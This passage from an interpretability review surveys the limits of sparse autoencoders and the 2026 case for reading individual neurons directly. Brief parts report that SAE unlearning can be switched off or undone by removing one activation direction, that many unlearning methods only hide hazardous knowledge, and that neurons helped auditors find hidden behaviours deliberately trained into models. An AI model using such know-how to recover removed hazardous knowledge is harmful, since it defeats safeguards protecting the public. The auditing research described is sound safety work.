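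RMU was not a perfect baseline either. After RMU, Gemma 2B chose option A on 62% of questions, up from 25%, and other researchers had recovered a significant part of the lost knowledge by removing a single direction from the model's activations. The SAE method doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can switch it off, and it could only protect a model that people use through a company's servers. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) later defended a version of the technique, and SAEBench adopted Farrell and colleagues' set-up as one of its tests, so researchers can check whether newer SAEs do better.

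## Do the learned latents describe the model, or partly the method?

The latents that an SAE learns partly reflect the method, because they depend on the dictionary size, the sparsity penalty and the random initialization as well as on the language model. This matters even to researchers who never wanted a classifier or a steering tool, because the original aim of SAEs was to list the concepts a model uses.

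A latent can be "good" in several ways. It may be interpretable, meaning that people can predict when it fires. It may be stable, meaning that it appears again in a second training run or a larger dictionary. Or it may match something the language model computes. A latent can be interpretable without being stable or matching the model's computation, but researchers often took interpretability as evidence of the other two.

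### Absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied a latent in a Gemma Scope SAE that seemed to fire on words beginning with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 means no false alarms or misses. But it did not fire on "short", although a linear probe could read the first letter from the same activation. A latent for variants of "short" fired instead.

The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with the probe's "starts with S" direction as the main latent's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Switching it off strongly affected the model's answer about the first letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" component from it, so the "short" latent had absorbed the more general concept.

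The sparsity penalty encourages this. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", both of length one and perpendicular. The word "short" always produces f₁ + f₂. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The general latent's encoder row is f₁ − δf₂, so its value on "short" is 1 − δ. The specific latent has a value of 1 and a decoder column of f₂ + δf₁. The reconstruction is

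(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the two activations add up to 2 − δ, so the penalty is lowest at δ = 1, when the general latent does not activate. In the proof, the specific latent's column can be longer than one. If the columns must have length one, as in the standard SAE, the sum still falls from 2 to √2.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones. They measured how often none of the main latents for a letter fired on a token that a probe identified as starting with that letter, while a single other latent carried the information. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. It probably understates absorption, because it leaves out cases where several latents absorb the concept together or the main latent fires weakly.

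First letters matter little, but a latent for deception could have the same kind of gap. The passages that activate it most strongly would not reveal the gap, because they show only where the latent fires. Such gaps are one possible reason for low recall, which Anthropic had found hard to measure in its Claude SAEs.

### Latents that change with the dictionary's size

Anthropic had already seen one latent for base64 text split into several in a larger dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* whether any dictionary size gives a canonical set of units, meaning a unique and complete set whose units cannot be broken down further.

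One test of completeness added latents from an SAE with 1,536 latents, one at a time, to an SAE with 768, both trained on GPT-2 small. If the reconstruction improves, the added latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and now counts it twice. Latents tended to improve the reconstruction when their cosine similarity to every direction in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Of the 1,536 latents, 657 (43%) fell below this threshold. One of them responded to "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a similarity of about 0.3.

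The smaller SAE had only as many latents as GPT-2 small's residual stream has dimensions, so it was bound to miss a lot. But the researchers also found new latents that improved reconstruction at each further doubling they examined, up to 12,288 latents.

They then tested whether latents could be broken down by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. The meta-SAE represented each direction with about four of its own 2,304 latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, German, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts leave out much of what distinguishes the original latents.

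Sparsity can also explain why latents merge concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one. The larger SAE is sparser, but it has replaced six basic concepts with nine compound ones.

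Somebody also chose the size of the meta-SAE, so there is no more reason to treat "scientist" as a basic unit than "Einstein". A language model might also treat Einstein as a single unit when it recalls facts about him. The experiments are good evidence that we shouldn't expect a larger dictionary to produce the right list of units, but they can't show which level of detail is right. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

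### Different seeds, different latents

Training an SAE starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed and compared the results. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. They saw the same problem in three language models, on two datasets and with several SAE designs. TopK SAEs reconstruct activations better than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, but their latents were harder to reproduce across seeds, even at the same sparsity.

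Anthropic's Arabic-script latent, which reappeared in a second model, came from a ReLU SAE. One matching latent is also weak evidence of how much of the whole dictionary would reappear.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) links part of the instability to massive activations, a few values far larger than the rest. It compares standard SAEs with versions that include a "bypass", using five seeds each. The table gives the percentage of latents shared between seeds, for the 50 highest-ranked latents and for the whole dictionary.

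| Model and design | Top 50, standard | Top 50, bypass | Dictionary, standard | Dictionary, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, TopK | 5.8 | 79.1 | 46.5 | 44.0 |
| GPT-2, ReLU with L1 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 75.3 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TopK | 60.4 | 91.3 | 66.8 | 67.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ReLU with L1 | 98.9 | 97.6 | 80.5 | 79.9 |

All of these SAEs had about 60 to 64 active latents per token, so sparsity doesn't explain the differences. The bypass made the highest-ranked TopK latents much more stable but barely changed the result for the dictionary as a whole. Some of the seed dependence therefore has a specific, fixable cause. But even with the bypass, more than half of the GPT-2 TopK latents and about a third of the Llama ones had no match in another run.

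Two teams could audit the same model with the same data and method and produce different lists of its concepts. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants an inventory of those concepts.

### Readable latents from untrained models

Anthropic's 2023 experiment with shuffled weights showed that latents from a scrambled model could get good interpretability scores. Heap and three co-authors reported in 2025 that SAEs could also interpret untrained transformers with random weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) lists this result among the known limitations of SAEs.

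The activations of a transformer with random weights still depend on the text it reads. Each token begins as its own vector, and random layers can mix these vectors without erasing the differences between them. An SAE can therefore learn a latent that fires on the word "river", and a description of that latent will be accurate, but it will describe a pattern in the text rather than anything the model learned.

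Latents from trained models can still be more informative than those from random models, as Anthropic's human scorer found. But researchers need to compare the latents' description scores with a random model's before treating those scores as evidence of what the trained model has learned.

### A synthetic test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues used artificial activations because the true features of real ones are unknown. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones to match the data.

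They tested four designs: TopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active latents over a batch instead of fixing the number for each token. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

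The researchers then made some features much rarer than others, as seems to be the case in real models. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

These percentages give every feature equal weight, although the most common feature fired on about one activation in 16 and the rarest on about one in 316,000. The distribution the researchers used implies that the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all firings, and the most common 43% for about 99%. The SAEs captured a much larger share of the firings than of the features. That may be enough to summarize a model in general terms, but safety researchers often look for things the model rarely does.

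#### What this implies for real models

This counterexample refutes the assumption that good reconstruction means an SAE has found the right features. The 9% figure is not an estimate of the share of features that SAEs find in a real model.

It is hard to tell whether SAEs work better or worse on real models than on artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues argue that real models are harder, because their artificial features fired independently and real ones are correlated. The absorption results support this. However, the artificial data were more crowded, with one active feature for every five dimensions, while the SAEs in the same researchers' main comparison on Gemma 2 2B had one active latent for about every 14. Two random directions also overlap about five times as much in the artificial data's 100 dimensions as in Gemma's 2,304, which makes the artificial features harder to separate.

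TopK did well on the simplified data, but on real activations it had no clear advantage over partly random versions of itself. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that its good recovery was an artefact of the simplified data. If so, the other designs' failure could be partly an artefact too.

### Random baselines on real models

For real activations, the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they kept one part at or near its random starting values. In the "frozen decoder" version, the decoder directions stay random and the rest of the SAE learns. In the "frozen encoder" version, each latent responds to a fixed random direction, and training adjusts only its threshold and the decoder. In the "soft-frozen decoder" version, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.

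The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds. The probing columns give accuracy when classifying texts using one latent or five. The editing test, RAVEL, measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
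|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version also scored 0.88 for automatic descriptions, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues' summary that their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs is too strong. It relies on comparing the trained SAE with whichever baseline does best on each test, and no single baseline does well on all of them. The soft-frozen version edits well but is worse at probing, while the frozen decoder probes well but is worse at editing. In the paper's appendix, which reports 30 comparisons for each measure across two language models, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, 21 for probing with one latent and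 20 for editing.

The baselines are also only partly random. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn when each latent should fire, and a probe uses that information. A soft-frozen direction can still move a long way, since a vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that direction. Under a stricter limit of 0.95, probing accuracy fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681, so this movement explains only part of the baselines' success.

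The frozen encoder is the most worrying comparison for probing. Its latents respond to random directions, yet the best single latent for each concept was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will fit a concept by chance. The trained SAE did better, but much of its apparent success could be achieved without learning what the latents should detect. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a judgment of the method.

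### Do latents correspond to steps in the model's computation?

Interventions give more direct evidence than descriptions or reconstruction. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied Gemma 2 2B on several tasks. In one, the prompt assigned a label to each pair of words, and the model had to find a pair among distracting words and give its label. The researchers switched off nine TopK latents that were active on nearly all such prompts. Accuracy on questions the model had previously answered correctly fell to 18.4%. Switching off nine other latents with similar levels of activity left it at 93.6% on average. The chosen latents clearly played a part in how the model performed the task.

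The effects of a single latent were much less consistent. Hoang and colleagues studied latents selected for their role in editing which country a city is in. They switched off one latent at a time in different contexts and recorded how the model's scores for every possible next token changed. The changes followed one shared direction for only 5 of 7,715 latents in a ReLU SAE, 14 of 1,167 in a TopK SAE and 6 of 1,750 in a Matryoshka SAE. The method found no clear pattern for many of the others.

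Inconsistent effects are sometimes expected. For example, a latent that helps the model copy a word should promote "apple" in one context and "car" in another. The experiment also covered only one layer of a small model, so the results could differ in larger models.

### How reliable are the benchmark scores?

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to measure more than sparsity and reconstruction. Besides the probing, editing and description tests above, it includes tests for absorption and unlearning. Two more tests are based on SHIFT, the method for removing misleading cues from a classifier. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures how much switching off selected latents reduces a classifier's bias. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether switching off the latents for one class harms detection of that class more than detection of other classes.

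In May 2026, David Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, published *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of six SAEBench tests. Chanin first ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different seeds. The last column below shows the smallest score difference between two SAEs, with one run each, that is reliable at the 95% level.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
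|---|---|---|
| Probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents switched off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents switched off | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP, two SAEs would have to differ by almost as much as the average score. SCR and TPP also had more basic faults. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. On artificial data, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

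Probing did better. On the artificial data, SAEs closer to the true features generally got higher probing scores, although nearly all scored above 0.99 on the easiest version, which made it hard to distinguish good SAEs from very good ones. The version with 113 datasets, from the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, was the most reliable test overall.

Most of the measures could not separate similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures showed differences between variants clearly larger than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored highest with each seed. Researchers who trained each variant once and picked the highest scorer could easily have picked a lucky seed.

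The audit also suggests that some of the close results in *Sanity Checks* may reflect tests too coarse to detect what training adds. In single-latent probing, the trained SAE and the frozen decoder differed by 0.029, less than the 0.035 that Chanin considers reliable for one run of that test. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three seeds, so the threshold doesn't apply exactly.

### Can better training fix these defects?

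#### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima, Karvonen and Nanda designed Matryoshka SAEs to keep general concepts intact as the dictionary grows. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls. The latents have a fixed order, and the SAE must reconstruct each activation several times, first with a small group of latents and then with larger groups that contain it. The reconstruction part of the loss becomes a sum:

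‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

Here x̂₁ uses only the smallest group and x̂ₙ uses the whole dictionary. To see why this discourages absorption, suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the smallest group and the "short" latent is not. On the word "short", the smallest group must represent "starts with S" without the "short" latent. Absorption of degree δ adds δ² to the group's squared error and, with an L1 penalty, reduces that penalty by λδ. The best value of δ is therefore λ/2, compared with 1 in the standard SAE. With λ = 0.1, the general latent would lose only 5% of its value on "short".

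This protection depends on the order of the latents. If both latents are in the smallest group, the SAE can absorb one into the other as before. The researcher also has to choose the sizes of the groups, so the design still has the dependence on human choices that Leask and colleagues described.

Results on synthetic data are discouraging for Matryoshka SAEs. They were among the designs that recovered 7–9% of the features in *Sanity Checks*, but those features had no hierarchy for the design to preserve. Korznikov and colleagues also used SynthSAEBench, whose artificial data has both general and specific features. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.31 for Matryoshka and 0.64 for TopK. This average doesn't measure absorption, so Matryoshka SAEs could still have fewer gaps in their general latents even though they match the full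 set of features less well.

#### Consistency across seeds

Song and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that researchers should prioritise consistency, and proposed a score for how well the latents from separate training runs match. The score can be computed without ground truth, and designs that improve reconstruction but reduce reproducibility would score lower.

Consistency across training runs is necessary for a unique list of features, but it doesn't prove that the list is correct. Absorption lowers the loss whatever the seed, so every run could learn the same faulty latents. A dictionary fixed in advance would be perfectly consistent and might have nothing to do with the model. The consistency score is therefore most useful for ruling out dictionaries, or as a check alongside tests that intervene on the model.

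#### Replacing the encoder

Some defects may come from the way SAEs compute their codes. In the worked example at the start, a single pass through the encoder could not find the right code when two overlapping directions were active. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* replaces the encoder with a method that revises the code repeatedly for each activation. If one latent explains part of the activation, the evidence for overlapping latents decreases. The method also speeds up learning for rare features, which standard training tends to miss.

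On Gemma 2 2B, the new method outperformed the SAEs it was compared with on probing and RAVEL. It kept improving as the dictionary grew from about 16,000 latents to 524,000, while the others mostly levelled off. At the largest size, it matched Gemma Scope on probing after training on about 6 million tokens, while Gemma Scope was trained on 8 billion. It also recovered known features more accurately in artificial data, which is better evidence that it finds the right directions. Comparing it with partly frozen versions of itself would help show how much of its advantage on real activations comes from learning better features.

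### Is an imperfect decomposition good enough?

Several critics still consider SAEs useful. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating the latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations instead of a complete list of what the model uses. On this view, two dictionaries can both be useful even if their latents differ.

This is a reasonable defence of SAEs as tools for exploration. A researcher who finds a suspicious latent can switch it off, strengthen it and test it on new text. If the model's behaviour changes as predicted, it doesn't matter much whether training with another seed would have produced the same latent. But on the pragmatic view, SAEs should be judged by their usefulness, and they had often done worse than simpler methods on practical tasks.

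If the latents depend partly on the method, safety researchers lose most of what they wanted from enumerating features. Finding a latent for deception can be informative, but failing to find one is weak evidence that the model has no such concept. The feature may be too rare for the SAE to have learned, it may be split among more specific latents, or it may appear only when the SAE is trained with a different random seed.

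## Are dictionaries needed if single neurons can be read?

The benchmark failures did not refute the original argument for SAEs. Researchers had trained dictionaries because they believed that neurons mixed unrelated concepts, so even a disappointing SAE seemed better than no readable units. In 2026, researchers at Transluce, Goodfire and Anthropic challenged that belief. If they are right, even a perfect SAE may be unnecessary for a model's MLP layers, because the neurons there are already readable.

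Neurons would also avoid several defects of SAEs. They are part of the model, so using them introduces no reconstruction error, and nobody has to choose a dictionary size or a second random seed. Researchers can follow the same neuron through a model's training, or compare it before and after fine-tuning, without training anything new.

### Tracing a circuit through neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues asked whether circuits made of neurons have to be larger than circuits made of SAE latents. They used a subject-verb agreement test that Marks and colleagues had applied to SAE circuits. Given an opening such as "The secretaries near the cars", Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers estimated how much each unit contributed to that preference, kept the top-ranked units, and replaced all the others with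 their average values.

Let m be the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. The quality of a circuit is then

Faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with every unit averaged) ÷ (m for the full model − m with every unit averaged)

Suppose the full model favours the right verb by 4 points, and by 0 when every unit is set to its average. A circuit that favours it by 3.8 points has a faithfulness of 3.8/4, or 0.95. The researchers also averaged out the circuit and left the rest of the model alone. The same ratio should then fall close to zero. If it doesn't, the circuit has missed part of what produces the behaviour.

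The result depended heavily on which values Arora and colleagues treated as neurons. An MLP first computes an activation for each neuron, then multiplies these activations by a matrix to produce the vector it adds to the residual stream. Earlier circuit studies had compared SAEs with the coordinates of that output vector. This was a poor baseline, because the matrix spreads each neuron's contribution over thousands of coordinates. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller than those built from output coordinates.

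SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller than neuron circuits until the researchers also changed the way they estimated each unit's contribution. Both methods they tried multiply the change in a unit's value between two versions of the sentence, one singular and one plural, by a slope:

Contribution = (value on original − value on altered version) × (change in m per unit of value)

Integrated Gradients, the usual method, averages the slope over steps between the two values. The researchers used ten steps, each requiring its own backward pass through the model, and the estimates can be noisy in deep networks. RelP requires only one backward pass and treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers, set to their values on the original sentence. For example, the activation function in Llama's MLP computes x · σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1, and RelP holds σ(x) constant. The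 simplification affects only the ranking, since the researchers tested the resulting circuits on the unmodified model.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect scores, and the paper's summary says around 100 are enough to control the behaviour. That was about as compact as circuits built from Llama Scope's SAEs, and tests on two Gemma 2 models with Gemma Scope supported this result. Equal compactness is enough to favour neurons here, because they need no training. But the task is simple grammar in four sentence templates, and better SAEs might produce smaller circuits than the public ones did. The connections were also less compact than the neurons. When the researchers removed edges between neurons as well, they had to keep about 100,000 to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

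#### From Dallas to Austin

A second experiment tested whether the neurons in a circuit made sense to people. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had used a type of transcoder to trace how Claude answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Arora and colleagues traced how the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B answers similar questions. They interpreted the neurons using descriptions that Choi, Huang and colleagues had published for every neuron in that model in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024).

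The Dallas circuit had 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and these fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the strength of any group except "state" altered the model's top answer in the way the group's description suggested. On most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

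This is good evidence that some neurons have a readable role in the model's reasoning. It is weaker evidence about the other 234 neurons in the circuit, since the researchers chose the 23 for their clear descriptions. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Goodfire's case that networks are "already clean"

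Nick Cammarata of Goodfire made a much broader claim in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition and that people can understand most neurons directly. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. It reverses Cammarata's earlier position, and Goodfire had offered access to SAE latents as a product in 2024, so neither Cammarata nor Goodfire had an obvious reason to want dictionaries to be unnecessary.

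The essay revisits InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 with a famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to a Chinese news report by 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes, including foxes' pointed faces and flames. Round shapes push its value in the opposite direction. Earlier researchers had generated images to activate the neuron as strongly as possible, and these were full of cat and dog parts because the training data contained so many cats and dogs.

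Cammarata also found that ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's architecture made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, without changing its size or training data. The "99%" in the headline of 高's report refers to image models, not language models.

Another experiment tested the superposition hypothesis more directly. According to 高, Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. If networks with too few neurons combine unrelated concepts in the same neuron, those 10 should have been hard to interpret. Instead, they covered broader but coherent categories. For example, one neuron detected curves, which had previously been split among ten detectors for different angles. However, *Toy Models of Superposition* predicts mixing only when features are rarely active, and simple shapes such as curves are common in images, so a layer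 that handles rare concepts would be a harder test.

#### How many neurons have one job?

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which count each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

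The new percentages depend on how many weak activations the auditor includes and what counts as one topic. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump, which one auditor might call a single topic and another might call three. Cammarata warns against treating the figures as precise, and included them partly because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts detecting new inputs related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Such explanations are easy to make up, because a long enough chain of associations can link almost any two inputs. For some neurons, Cammarata observed each step as it happened during training, which is much better evidence than a chain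 invented afterwards.

#### The companion paper

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, including Cammarata, reported more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. When the team set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero for each token, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

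Tigges and colleagues then traced what drove each neuron and how later parts of the model used its output, and grouped the results into "modes", or distinct computational roles. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also estimate the neuron's value at each token. Replacing the neuron's values with these estimates undid 73% of the reversible damage caused by switching the neuron off. The descriptions could also be used to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion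 tokens.

The 73% result is more impressive because it measures an effect on the model and requires the description to get the strength of each activation roughly right. Random text is an easy comparison, since a vague description such as "sports" could pass for a neuron that responds only to tennis serves. AxBench included difficult negatives for this reason. Both results also favour strong activations, where Bricken and colleagues had found that descriptions of SAE latents worked best.

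Tigges and colleagues included random-direction baselines in their analysis of computational roles. Such controls are important because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* showed that latents with random encoder directions did surprisingly well. But the 95% and 73% figures are not relative to a random-direction baseline, so they do not show how much easier a neuron is to describe than an arbitrary mixture of neurons.

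### Few neurons, or a small share of very many?

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a LessWrong post by the group inneratom-ai (2026), replies to the 2.9% result. It applies the same limit on lost accuracy to 23 open models and measures how many neurons each must keep per token. Larger models needed more neurons, though these were a smaller share of their total. The table shows the smallest and largest model in each family of dense models, which use every MLP for every token.

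| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The model Goodfire tested kept a much smaller share, about 7.8%, but that figure excludes its shared expert, an MLP that processes every token and that Goodfire did not prune. Including the shared expert raises the share to about 18%, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together.

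The group also questioned how much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the neurons themselves, because an expert neuron processes only the tokens that the model's router sends to its expert. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. The group had not yet repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends less on the token's identity.

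These results show that even if each neuron can be read, reading them one by one is not enough to understand what a large model does with a token, because hundreds of thousands of neurons may matter at once. SAEs were meant to help with this problem by giving a short list of active latents, although each list covers only one point in the model and leaves out part of the activation.

### What neurons add to the model's output

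Most earlier studies judged a neuron by the text that activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 23 November 2026) looked instead at what the neuron contributes. Shone did the work in Anthropic's Fellows programme, and Dunlap is at Anthropic. Each MLP neuron has one fixed output vector, which the model multiplies by the neuron's activation and adds to the residual stream. A neuron can therefore respond to many kinds of text and still do the same thing each time.

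They read these vectors with the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Elie's *J-space, open models* describes the method as nudging the residual stream at one layer, recording how the final layer changes, and averaging the response over many texts. The result is a matrix that converts a direction at that layer into its typical effect on the model's scores for different words.

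One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B shows the difference between describing a neuron by its inputs and describing it by its outputs. It responds to prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel, so it looks clearly polysemantic from its inputs. But in both cases it promotes the word "John". The description by Choi and colleagues, which is based on when the neuron activates, does not mention the name.

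Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Because this is a share of cases rather than neurons, it does not mean that 99% of neurons respond to a single topic. The lens also translates everything into words, so it could miss any part of a vector that has no clear effect on a particular word.

Shone and Dunlap tested two other common objections to studying neurons. The first is that each layer uses its own code, so researchers would have to learn what neurons mean separately for every layer. But when neurons' outputs were moved to other layers, they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The second objection, that facts are spread over many neurons, had more support. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented related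 concepts. Researchers can therefore read the parts of a stored fact, but they can't expect to find or delete the whole fact at a single neuron.

#### Neurons on safety tasks

The companion post, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons were useful in open-weight models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons from their descriptions, the passages that activated them most, and their J-lens readings. Neither method required training a dictionary or labelling examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled data. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

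The detection result resembles the SAE results on classification, so having labels is still an advantage when neurons replace SAEs. But neurons can also find concepts without labels, and they do so without training a dictionary, which weakens one of the main practical arguments for SAEs.

Neurons have a clearer advantage when comparing two versions of a model, because each neuron in a fine-tuned model has an exact counterpart in the original. Shone and Dunlap used this correspondence to look for hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models, and found that neurons helped an auditor discover them. They also concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. Such work fits the current aims of Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that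 the team now puts more weight on near-term safety than on fully decomposing models.

### Would the results hold on other text and other models?

A neuron description that works on ordinary text may fail on the unusual inputs that safety researchers worry about. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises this objection to Goodfire's work and suggests harder tests, including jailbreaks, system prompts, nonsense, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The post also proposes a useful standard, that an explanation of a neuron should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

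Averaging makes this problem worse, because a 2.9% rise in loss over a large body of text could hide a serious failure on rare inputs. Some of the weak activations that Goodfire removed might matter for those inputs. SAEs have a similar weakness with rare features, so this is not a reason to prefer dictionaries to neurons.

Only the leading labs can check whether the findings apply to their private models. Cammarata reports similar results for open models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, so size alone probably wouldn't prevent the findings from applying. Unpublished architectures could, though testingthewaters expects at least some of the work to transfer.

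By contrast, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, explained AlexNet, an older image model, more completely than its neurons did and were easier for people to understand. Cammarata attributes much of the trouble with early networks to their architecture, which could explain the difference. Arora and colleagues similarly suggest that the gated MLPs in newer language models may have made neurons sparser.

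### What this means for superposition

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because a model's features could lie in directions that each involve several neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes this point, citing a glossary by Neel Nanda. Neurons that each respond to one feature are more informative, because they are evidence against superposition in their layer.

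Toy models support superposition among neurons less than they once seemed to. One small network appeared to compute 100 separate functions with only 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the network's advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs. The advantage vanished without the mixing. This removes one candidate example but does not rule out others.

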